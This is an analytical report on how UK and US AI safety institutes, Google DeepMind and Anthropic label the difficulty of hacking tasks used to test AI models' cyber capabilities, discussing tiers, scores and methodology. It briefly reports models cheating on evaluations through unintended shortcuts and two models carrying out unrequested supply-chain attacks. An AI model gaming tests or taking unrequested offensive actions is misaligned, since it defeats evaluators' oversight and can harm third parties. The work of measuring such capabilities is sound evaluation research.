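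In the December report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI give the same version of Sonnet 46% at apprentice level (six of 13 tasks), up from 36% (five of 14) in November. Sonnet also solved a practitioner-level exploitation task called trading game. With so few tasks in a tier, a score can change by several points if a model solves one more task by luck or if one task is moved to another tier.

### How much help the model needed

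UK AISI also examined more closely three tasks that the model had failed on its own, to find out how little human help it needed to succeed. A tester either added hints about the solution to the instructions or watched the model work and corrected it when it got stuck.

On DNS Cache Poisoning, the upgraded Sonnet found all the devices on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but it could not carry the plan out, even with the tester's help. On Cookie Injection, it sometimes suggested the right vulnerability but could not write a working exploit, even after the tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. On My Place, a private task that UK AISI places between practitioner and expert level, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities. It showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw at the core of the task.

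All three tasks count as failures in the pass@10 scores, but these trials show where the model fell short. They come closer to measuring uplift, because a real attacker could also give the model hints and corrections. However, the testers were specialists, and UK AISI did not test how apprentices would do with the model's help.

### The American half of the test

US AISI ran the models on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four contests that it describes as professional-level. It listed each challenge with its first solve time instead of rating it by skill level. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 35%.

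The first solve times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, although every challenge came from a "professional-level" contest. None of the four models tested solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. US AISI could therefore express the models' limit as a recorded human time, which UK AISI could not do with its levels. The times are only a rough guide because team sizes differed between contests and the times for one contest cover only the top eight teams. US AISI wrote that more extensive human trials under controlled conditions would allow more precise comparisons.

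### What UK AISI did not publish

UK AISI attached a caveat to the labels: "there is no guarantee that these tasks reflect realistic workflows for the indicated actors." An apprentice-level task requires skills that an apprentice should have, but it may not resemble what an apprentice attacker would do. A criminal with two years' experience might never need to break out of a chroot jail, and might spend most of a week on fake emails, which the suite did not test.

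UK AISI published example ratings for a handful of the tasks but did not report how often its in-house researcher changed a proposed rating, or by how much. It also did not report whether two experts rating the tasks separately would have chosen the same levels. This would have been hard to learn from the procedure, since the researcher started from the creator's proposal. UK AISI lists the "lack of blinded difficulty grading" among its reasons for caution when comparing public and private tasks.

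The institutes did publish such checks for other parts of their work. In May 2024, UK AISI reported how far graders agreed on chemistry and biology answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Human graders reached 0.8 with one another, while the automated grader reached 0.52 with humans. In the Sonnet report, US AISI compared an automated grader's scores for harmful answers with those of its own staff on 50 examples, and the scores matched exactly on 32.

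The correction for chance would matter for the hacking tasks because most of them are in one tier. Two reviewers who each sorted 46 tasks at random into groups of 29, 14 and 3 would still agree on about 49% of them. Reviewers who agreed on 75% would therefore have a kappa of only about 0.5.

Even if experts agreed on the levels, the levels might not match what people can do. UK AISI could test this by giving the tasks to software engineers with no security background and to professionals with two, five and fifteen years of experience. If the labels are right, most apprentices should solve the apprentice-level tasks and most software engineers should not. UK AISI published no such trial with the 2024 scale, so its levels are expert predictions of who could solve each task.

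## "Expert-level" results in the UK institute's reports of 2025 and 2026

The expert tier had only two tasks when UK AISI published its scale in November 2024. By April 2026 AISI had enlarged the tier, and the score on expert-level tasks was the main contest-style result in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The definition of "expert", the token budget and the number of attempts all changed between those dates.

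### How many years of experience

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives two definitions of an apprentice. Its list of milestones gives less than one year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years, as the 2024 scale did. AISI does not explain the mismatch. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, again gives roughly one to three years, so the shorter period is probably a mistake in the list and not a new definition. The mistake may come from a looser sentence in the *Trends Report*, which says that two years earlier models could barely complete tasks requiring one year of expertise.

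The slip makes progress look larger than it was, because readers of the milestones see models go from near-beginner level in 2023 to veteran level in 2025.

AISI's definition of an expert changed from a veteran with deep knowledge in 2024, with no number of years given, to someone with at least ten years of experience in the 2025 glossary. The press notice that announced the report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first expert-level task a model completed as "requiring up to 10 years of experience". This wording makes ten years the maximum instead of the minimum and, taken literally, would put the task in the practitioner tier, which covers three to ten years.

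| Source | Apprentice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 scale | 1–3 years | Veteran, no number of years |
| Trends Report, milestones | Less than 1 year | Typically 10 years or more |
| Trends Report, glossary | 1–3 years | At least 10 years |
| Government press notice | No definition | Up to 10 years |
| AISI, July 2026 | Roughly 1–3 years | 10 years or more |

The glossary also matches the tiers to types of attacker. It lists "less-skilled hackers for hire" and opportunistic criminals under apprentice, and ransomware developers under practitioner. It omits the 2024 scale's two nation-state levels. A high score on practitioner-level tasks does not make a model equivalent to a ransomware developer, who also has to choose victims, get into their networks and collect the money.

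AISI itself sometimes treats a task's skill rating as a comparison with people. In the PDF version of the report, AISI wrote in the title of its chart of hacking scores that models perform such tasks "as well as technical non-experts". The chart shows success rates on tasks that AISI had rated as non-expert, but no scores from actual non-experts.

### From apprentice tasks to the first expert-level solve

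In late 2023 the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks. The success rate was just over 10% in early 2024, passed 20% in the last quarter of that year and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025.

These are average success rates over ten attempts per task (pass@1). AISI's 2024 reports used pass@10, so the 36% that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on apprentice-level tasks in November 2024 is not directly comparable. Its pass@1 score would have been lower unless it had succeeded on every attempt at the tasks it solved.

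The report's charts show the best score so far. That line can never fall, and when several models are close together, it tends to show the score of whichever one got lucky. This hardly matters for a rise from 9% to 50%, but it could matter for small steps between one record and the next.

The first expert-level solve is a much weaker result than the apprentice trend. AISI does not name the model or report how many of its attempts succeeded, and one success would have been enough for the milestone. The result shows that at least one model could solve an expert-level task, but not that it could do so regularly.

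### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

About a year later, in April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. At the end of that month, it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used 95 tasks in four tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

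| Model | Success rate, expert tier | Successes implied, out of 105 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

If AISI ran each task five times, as it did for Mythos Preview, the expert tier probably had 21 tasks. Each model would then have made 105 attempts, and 21 is the only number of tasks from 1 to 34 for which whole numbers of successes give all four percentages. A tier of more than 34 tasks is unlikely, because the full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026 and at least 62 of them were below expert level.

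The 62 tasks come from a subset of 70 that AISI keeps for comparing new models with old ones. The subset has 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks. Its expert-level scores are coarse, since a model that attempts each expert task five times has 40 attempts, and each extra success adds 2.5 percentage points.

Mythos Preview scored 73% in one report and 68.6% in the next. On 21 tasks, 73% corresponds to 77 successes in 105 attempts, five more than in the later report. AISI did not explain the difference in its posts of May and July 2026. It may have run the model again, in which case chance could easily account for the difference, or it may have changed some of the tasks. A different version of the model is a less likely cause, because the newer version AISI received that spring did better on AISI's tests.

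### How large the error is

In the Trends Report, AISI calculates the uncertainty of a score from the variation between tasks. It takes the model's success rate on each task, finds the standard deviation of those rates, and divides by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates / √(number of tasks)

The standard error of GPT-5.5's score on the 21 tasks depends on how its 75 successes were spread across them. If all the tasks were equally hard for the model, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. If it always solved 15 tasks and never solved the other six, the error would be about 10 points. In the second case, AISI would need more expert-level tasks to reduce the error, because running each task even fifty times would not help.

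GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts, a difference well within the margin of error for each. Its 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is better evidence of progress, especially if both models attempted the same tasks.

Models can also get a flag without doing what the task was meant to test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An attempt that reaches the flag by a shortcut counts towards the expert-level score unless the testers remove it.

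### What a larger budget adds

The expert-level results of 2026 come from much longer attempts than AISI used to allow. In its April report, the chart for the practitioner and expert tiers starts with models from August 2025, and AISI gave each model five attempts of up to 50 million tokens. The chart for the two lower tiers goes back to November 2022, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On those tiers, models up to Claude 4 Opus had ten attempts, and those from GPT-5 onwards had five.

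The first expert-level solve, in the second quarter of 2025, was probably achieved with a token limit far below 50 million. In March 2026 AISI described 50 million as substantially more than evaluators typically allow. Like OpenAI, it used compaction so that models could use that many tokens. To show how much the limit can matter, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

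The rise from a first solve in 2025 to about 70% in April 2026 reflects both better models and longer runs, and AISI has not published expert-level scores that would separate the two effects. Better models probably account for most of the rise, because AISI found that older models gain less from extra tokens and would not have caught up with the same budget. Run length does not affect the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, provided AISI gave both the same limit.

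The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. In July 2026, AISI estimated the length of task that the best models could complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Better scaffolding has a similar effect, though AISI has measured it only on other tasks. The gain of nearly 10 points in the Trends Report came from one model on a development set, with 15 attempts per task for one scaffold and 10 for the other, so it can't simply be added to the expert-level scores. But it shows that a few weeks of engineering can make a bigger difference than a three-point gap between two models. For its estimates of task length, AISI keeps a simple scaffold so that it can compare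 models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

### Expert-level tasks and long tasks

One would expect expert-level tasks to be the ones that take people longest. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest otherwise.

In May 2026 AISI reported results for the six tasks in its suite that take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. Yet even with a much larger budget, the same model failed 29% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. If AISI drew on the same suite for both results, GPT-5.5's failures were on expert-level tasks that a human expert should finish in under eight hours.

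This is possible because the label and the time measure different things. One task might require unusual knowledge of how a processor handles memory but take an expert with that knowledge only an hour, while another might need only ordinary skill and a lot of patience. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human security expert could spend about 12 hours on it. For a model that reads and writes code quickly, a long task of that kind may be easier than a short one that depends on a single insight.

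AISI has timed few people on the six longest tasks, so some may take less time than it estimates. But errors in those estimates would not explain why the model fails on tasks with shorter estimates.

### The Last Ones

The cyber range AISI has reported on most often is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

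Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps over the 10 attempts, so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in the April test, averaged 16 steps and never completed all of them.

Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI reported 3 of 10 in May. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. On its own, the improvement from three to six could be due to chance, because ten attempts is a small sample. However, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range for an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

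AISI has never seen a model finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the 2.5 million tokens it allows for lower-tier tasks, every model would have failed, so counting completed attacks would have shown no difference between them.

In July 2026 AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the range, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

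The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. It has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through it. AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but made no stronger claim.

Until 2025 AISI also used its skill tiers inside ranges. In the Trends Report it labelled the first three of nine flags in one range as non-expert, apprentice and apprentice. Models were increasingly able to get the first flag, but their success rates on the two apprentice-level flags remained low. By then the best models were solving half of the separate apprentice-level tasks, so tasks with the apprentice label were considerably harder for models in a network than on their own. For the range The Last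 Ones, AISI instead reports steps and an estimate of human hours.

### The tiers after GPT-5.5

AISI was still using its four tiers in July 2026, when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model it had tested in hacking, performed about as well in all four tiers as models released four months earlier. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month used no tiers and relied on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

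As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no evaluation of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra like those it had published for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its posts on Astra and Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model, were about unsanctioned behaviour. AISI saw both models carry out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Astra did so in simulations and Mythos 5 in a cyber evaluation.

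AISI wrote in May that the newest models it had tested were at the limit of what its suite of separate tasks could measure, which is one reason to expect fewer tier scores. It added that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate task lengths.

In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which it introduced by describing the range's defences rather than assigning a human skill level. AISI built it with the US company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range is the network of a fictional research company, with separate Windows systems for corporate use, administration and research, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model starts with access to the network but no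 login details. It must obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no deliberately planted attack route.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so the range was easier than AISI had intended.

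Even so, the models had to find their own way through a hardened network, and AISI saw them design experiments and build tools to do it.

### "Expert-level" in the press

The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that GPT-5.5 had "edged out" Anthropic's model on "isolated expert-level security tasks". "Isolated" reflects AISI's main qualification, but "edged out" is generous for a lead of three successes in 105 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the two models comparable, which is closer to the evidence.

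Digital Today dropped the human comparison and gave GPT-5.5's 71.4% as its result on the "highest-difficulty set of tasks". This is less vivid but arguably more accurate, because it describes the tasks' place in AISI's own ordering without implying anything about experts. The article also said that the range, The Last Ones, simulates real network environments "and defenses", but the range has no defenses.

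News reports on Zero Energy contained no skill tier that readers could misread, but they still emphasized the fastest time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* based its title on the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and gave the median of about 15 hours further down. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported only that the model took just over five hours.

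## Google DeepMind: easy, medium and hard

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, grades its hacking tasks as easy, medium or hard. The labels don't mention people, but the company's reports explain them by reference to students and professionals. Since 2025, the company has used the hard tasks mainly to show when a new Gemini model needs closer attention.

### The suite of 2024

The three grades date from a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), each grade corresponds to one collection of CTF tasks. The easy tasks come from InterCode-CTF, a public set drawn from picoCTF. Google DeepMind supplied the medium tasks, and the hard ones come from Hack the Box, a commercial site where people practise hacking. A task's grade therefore depends on its source, much as OpenAI's first tiers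 depended on the level of the contest.

By mid-2025 the suite was no longer much use for comparing models. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 easy tasks, 11 of the 13 medium tasks and one of the 13 hard tasks. Google DeepMind concluded that the easy and medium tasks had become too easy and that the hard tasks, from Hack the Box, were still too difficult.

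### Choosing what to test

Google DeepMind had by then built a second set of tasks, which Rodriguez and colleagues designed to cover a whole attack. They divided attacks into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives (such as stealing data).

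The team then chose to study kinds of attack that are common, do serious damage and would probably benefit from AI. It drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as well as public incident databases and security companies' reports. The paper counts seven kinds but describes six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, SQL injection, and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

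Within each kind of attack, the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most. A stage can be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of time, labour or specialist knowledge, or because the attacker cannot easily repeat it against many targets. AI that helps with a bottleneck could greatly reduce the resources needed for the whole attack, but speeding up a stage that already needed few resources would change little.

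To check its choice of bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated the days of work and the direct costs, such as hardware, for a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. The team converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Weaponization took the largest share, about 36% on average, followed by reconnaissance with 19%.

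These estimates have a clear human reference point because they give the number of days a particular kind of person would need. But they apply to stages of past attacks, and Google DeepMind published no such estimates for the test tasks.

### Fifty private tasks

Google DeepMind developed 50 unpublished tasks with Pattern Labs, a security company. Some require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single program or machine. Others require it to carry out an operation without alerting security software, or to reach a goal across several connected machines. Eighteen of the 50 are variants of the other 32, so the results are not fully independent.

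Rodriguez and colleagues write that the grades are based on expert judgement and calibration against public tasks, but they do not name the experts or the tasks. A grade indicates how strong an attacker would have to be to solve the task, which is close to the method UK AISI used in 2024. The table compares the paper's definitions with the explanations Google DeepMind later gave in its Gemini reports.

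| Grade | Tasks | Definition in the 2025 paper | Explanation in Gemini reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | Checks that the model can follow simple orders | None |
| Easy | 8 | Common flaw in a new setting, not well hidden; practitioners with limited experience should manage it | College student |
| Medium | 28 | Several steps, such as combining flaws | Graduate student |
| Hard | 12 | Different kinds of insight and a non-trivial implementation; can challenge even experienced practitioners | Experienced cybersecurity professional |

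The paper therefore ties two of its four grades to practitioners' experience, but none to a solve time. The Gemini reports describe a typical person for each of the three main grades. The two sets of descriptions don't quite match. A task that can challenge experienced practitioners is harder than one at their level, and a practitioner with limited experience may know much more about hacking than a college student. The paper mentions no person for medium tasks, and the Gemini reports do not specify what the graduate student has studied. Google DeepMind reports no trial in which students or professionals attempted the tasks.

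The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies' safety practices, turned these explanations into labels. It lists InterCode-CTF as "undergraduate level", the in-house suite as "graduate-level" and Hack the Box as "professional level". UK AISI had used tasks from picoCTF, the source of InterCode-CTF, as its high-school level, so tasks from the same contest have been labelled both high-school and undergraduate.

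### Two sets of results for one model

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could run up to 30 commands per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, a command's output or the model's own text. Two versions of the paper give different results for the same model.

| Version of the paper | Strawman | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
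|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 50 |
| Later | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 | 11 of 50 |

The paper does not explain the change. Moving tasks between grades cannot account for all of it, because the total would have stayed at 12. The team may have run the model again, corrected an error or altered some tasks.

The revision matters most for the hard grade. In the earlier version, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved no hard tasks, while a reader of the later one could say that it had begun to solve them. Under the explanation in the Gemini reports, the later result would count as a first success at the level of an experienced professional. But the difference depends on one task and could be due to chance. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in 30 attempts about 45% of the time.

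The success rate per attempt shows less progress than the number of tasks solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), including some on the two strawman tasks. If it made about 25 attempts at each of those two tasks, the average per task, and always succeeded, its success rate on the other 48 was about 13%.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills for real operations and could not significantly help with high-impact attacks. That conclusion holds under either set of results.

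### Setting an alarm below the danger level

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The relevant one here, Cyber Uplift Level 1, concerns substantial help with high-impact attacks. The company also sets internal alert thresholds well below the critical levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company expects no model to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. A model that crosses the threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level.

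The Gemini reports use 48 of the Pattern Labs tasks, leaving out the two strawman tasks, and call this set the "key skills benchmark". The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once, as Google DeepMind reported in 2025.

| Published | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not given |
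| May | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 50 |
| July | Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to June version | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 50 per version |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | 50 |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 11 of 12 | 75 |

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger Google DeepMind's alert. The company concluded in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model had not reached the critical level but that later models might do so in the foreseeable future. It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The card gives the model's scores but not the score that triggers the alert.

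In July Google DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on the hard tasks as surprisingly strong. The model had solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks and exactly half of the medium ones. The two grades therefore did not separate harder tasks from easier ones for this model, although with so few hard tasks this could be due to chance.

In the same report, Google DeepMind also used "hard" for two quite different groups of tasks, both of which it describes as being at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the 13 hard tasks in the 2024 suite and six of the 12 in the new one.

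### When the tasks change and the grade stays

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved four hard tasks in August, two fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro in July. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind had made a few of the tasks more realistic, which also made them more difficult and lowered the scores of older models. On the revised set, Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

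The number of attempts changed too, which matters most for tasks a model rarely solves. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 10 to 30 attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than 2.5 Pro, later had 200. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% with 10 attempts, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200.

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably combine attempts by two versions of the model. The August card lists 50 attempts for each model in a family made up of the May and June versions, and a later report lists 100 for "Gemini 2.5 Pro". If Google DeepMind pooled the attempts, a task counted as solved when either version solved it once, and each version on its own may have solved fewer than six hard tasks.

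### Eleven of twelve

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, against six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concentrated on those tasks. The company had retired the 2024 suite, which it thought added little.

The model used a shortcut that the designers had not intended on two of the 11 tasks it solved. Google DeepMind's experts read the records of those attempts and judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended, so they counted both. Without them, the score would be nine of 12, which is still a clear gain.

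It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the model itself. Google DeepMind attributes part of it to larger attempt budgets, but Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each task, fewer than the 100 the company lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other changes in the test conditions are more likely to have helped. Gemini 3 Pro could take more than the 40 steps earlier models were allowed, and it had web search, a tool for reading long files and Python on Windows machines. The company warns against strict comparisons between models, explaining that it puts measuring its newest models accurately ahead of keeping conditions the same. That priority is sensible for a safety decision, but the changed conditions weaken the claim that the model solves nearly twice as many tasks as its predecessors.

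Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard tasks and was above the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. It based this on 13 new tasks, also developed with Pattern Labs, that simulate complete attacks and are closer to real ones than the hard tasks are. In one kind, the model must gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 tasks from start to finish.

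Google DeepMind has also reported the same alert for models with very different scores. One had solved four hard tasks and another 11, although Google DeepMind had revised some of the tasks and the framework in between. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) by a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that this model reached the threshold too. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already crossed the threshold, so the alert alone cannot show an improvement, although ConductAtlas takes it as a sign of greater hacking ability. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* to capture significant risks below the critical levels.

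### What a neutral grade gives up

Grades such as "easy" and "hard" suit Google DeepMind's purpose, which is to raise an alarm when a new model does much better than the last one on tasks that matter for real attacks. That doesn't require a comparison with humans. A headline about "11 of 12 hard tasks" is also less likely to mislead than one about professional-level hacking, because "hard" doesn't imply that the model can do a professional's job.

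Outside readers cannot judge how difficult a "hard" task is, because the tasks are private and Google DeepMind publishes neither solve times nor scores from people who tried them. US AISI, by contrast, listed first solve times for Cybench. External testers compared Gemini 3 Pro with people and found it faster on some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but Google DeepMind gives no times and does not connect the comparison to its grades.

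Google DeepMind also loses much of the benefit of neutral words by explaining the grades in terms of students and professionals. This human comparison is less well supported than UK AISI's levels, which at least specify years of experience for apprentices and practitioners. The ten Google experts who estimated how many days of work Stuxnet took could have done the same for the 12 hard tasks, or been timed trying to solve them. Anthropic's reports include Pattern Labs' own difficulty score, but the Gemini reports give only the three grades.

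## Anthropic: comparison with students, outside scoring and live contests

Anthropic has compared Claude's progress in hacking to a student's progress from school to university. It has also graded its test tasks with a difficulty score designed by an outside company and entered Claude in live contests, which allow a more direct comparison with human teams. By 2026 its newest models solved every task in one of its main tests, and skill labels had become less useful for telling those models apart.

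### From high school to undergraduate

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that in one year Claude had improved in CTF exercises "from the level of a high schooler to the level of an undergraduate." These levels describe the model, so they are a result tier.

The evidence was Claude's scores on two public sets of tasks. On InterCode-CTF, which Google DeepMind uses as its easy grade, Claude rose from solving fewer than a quarter of the tasks to solving nearly all of them in under a year. On Cybench, a set of 40 contest challenges that US AISI also used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, while Anthropic's best model a year earlier had solved about 5%.

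Anthropic describes the InterCode tasks as designed for high-school competitions, and US AISI describes the contests behind Cybench as professional-level, so neither set is aimed at undergraduates. "Undergraduate" seems to be Anthropic's word for a model that solves nearly all of the InterCode tasks and some of the Cybench tasks. The post contains no student scores on either set. Anthropic does compare Claude with people in biology, reporting that the model went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them on the same test.

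The improvement is probably real. Anthropic wrote extra challenges to make sure that Claude had not simply seen the solutions in training. But a one-word label for Claude's level does not show how uneven its skills were. According to the same post, Claude still struggled to find flaws in programs without their source code and to attack machines across a network.

### The Claude 4 suite

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted tasks by the skill they test and graded them easy, medium or hard. The table shows how many tasks Opus 4 solved at least once in 30 attempts (pass@30). The totals are sums of the published figures.

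| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Network | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – |
| Total | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 |

Sonnet 4 solved 21 easy, 2 medium and 2 hard tasks. The easy tasks were clearly easier for both models, but the difference between medium and hard is less clear. Sonnet 4 did about equally well on medium and hard tasks, and Opus 4 solved the only hard reverse-engineering task but failed both medium ones. The hard grade also mostly tests cryptography, which accounts for 9 of its 14 tasks.

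Allowing 30 attempts favors a model that rarely succeeds. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, a report on the same tests, describes a task in which the model must use a flaw in a website to read a protected file and get its contents out through a PDF. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, and Opus 4 in well over half. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded once in 30 attempts, it would get the same credit as Opus 4. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem for the network tasks, noting that success after many attempts may not help novices, who need the model to work on its own, but could still help experts.

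Irregular and Anthropic give different sizes for the suite. Irregular reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 tasks (65%) and Sonnet 4 solved 25 of 48 (52%). Anthropic reports the same numbers of solved tasks, but its categories add up to 58 tasks, which lowers the rates to 53% and 43%. Anthropic's count includes Cybench tasks, so up to 39 of the 58 are public contest challenges.

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) described a trend of models moving toward "human-level" offensive ability in some scenarios. A newcomer could solve the suite's easy tasks, but the hard ones need an expert, so "human-level" could refer to almost any part of the suite.

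### How SOLVE turns a task into a number

The grades in the Claude 4 card come from SOLVE, a scoring system created by Pattern Labs, which later renamed itself Irregular. The company had already used SOLVE in the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, the system is meant to let testers say that a model consistently solves tasks of difficulty 3, struggles at 5 and fails at 7, without paying people to attempt every task.

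A judge who knows the intended solution scores the task from 0 to 10 on four components:

- code analysis: how long, complex and readable the code is, and how much of it an attacker must examine
- vulnerability discovery: how complicated the flaw is, and whether it lies in one function or in the interaction between several programs
- exploit development: how many techniques the attack needs, and how hard it is to deliver
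- expert knowledge: how much specialist knowledge, such as advanced cryptography, the task requires

The formula that combines them is a "smooth maximum", which keeps the total close to the score of the hardest component. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which presents an extension of the system to whole attacks, gives this version:

score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

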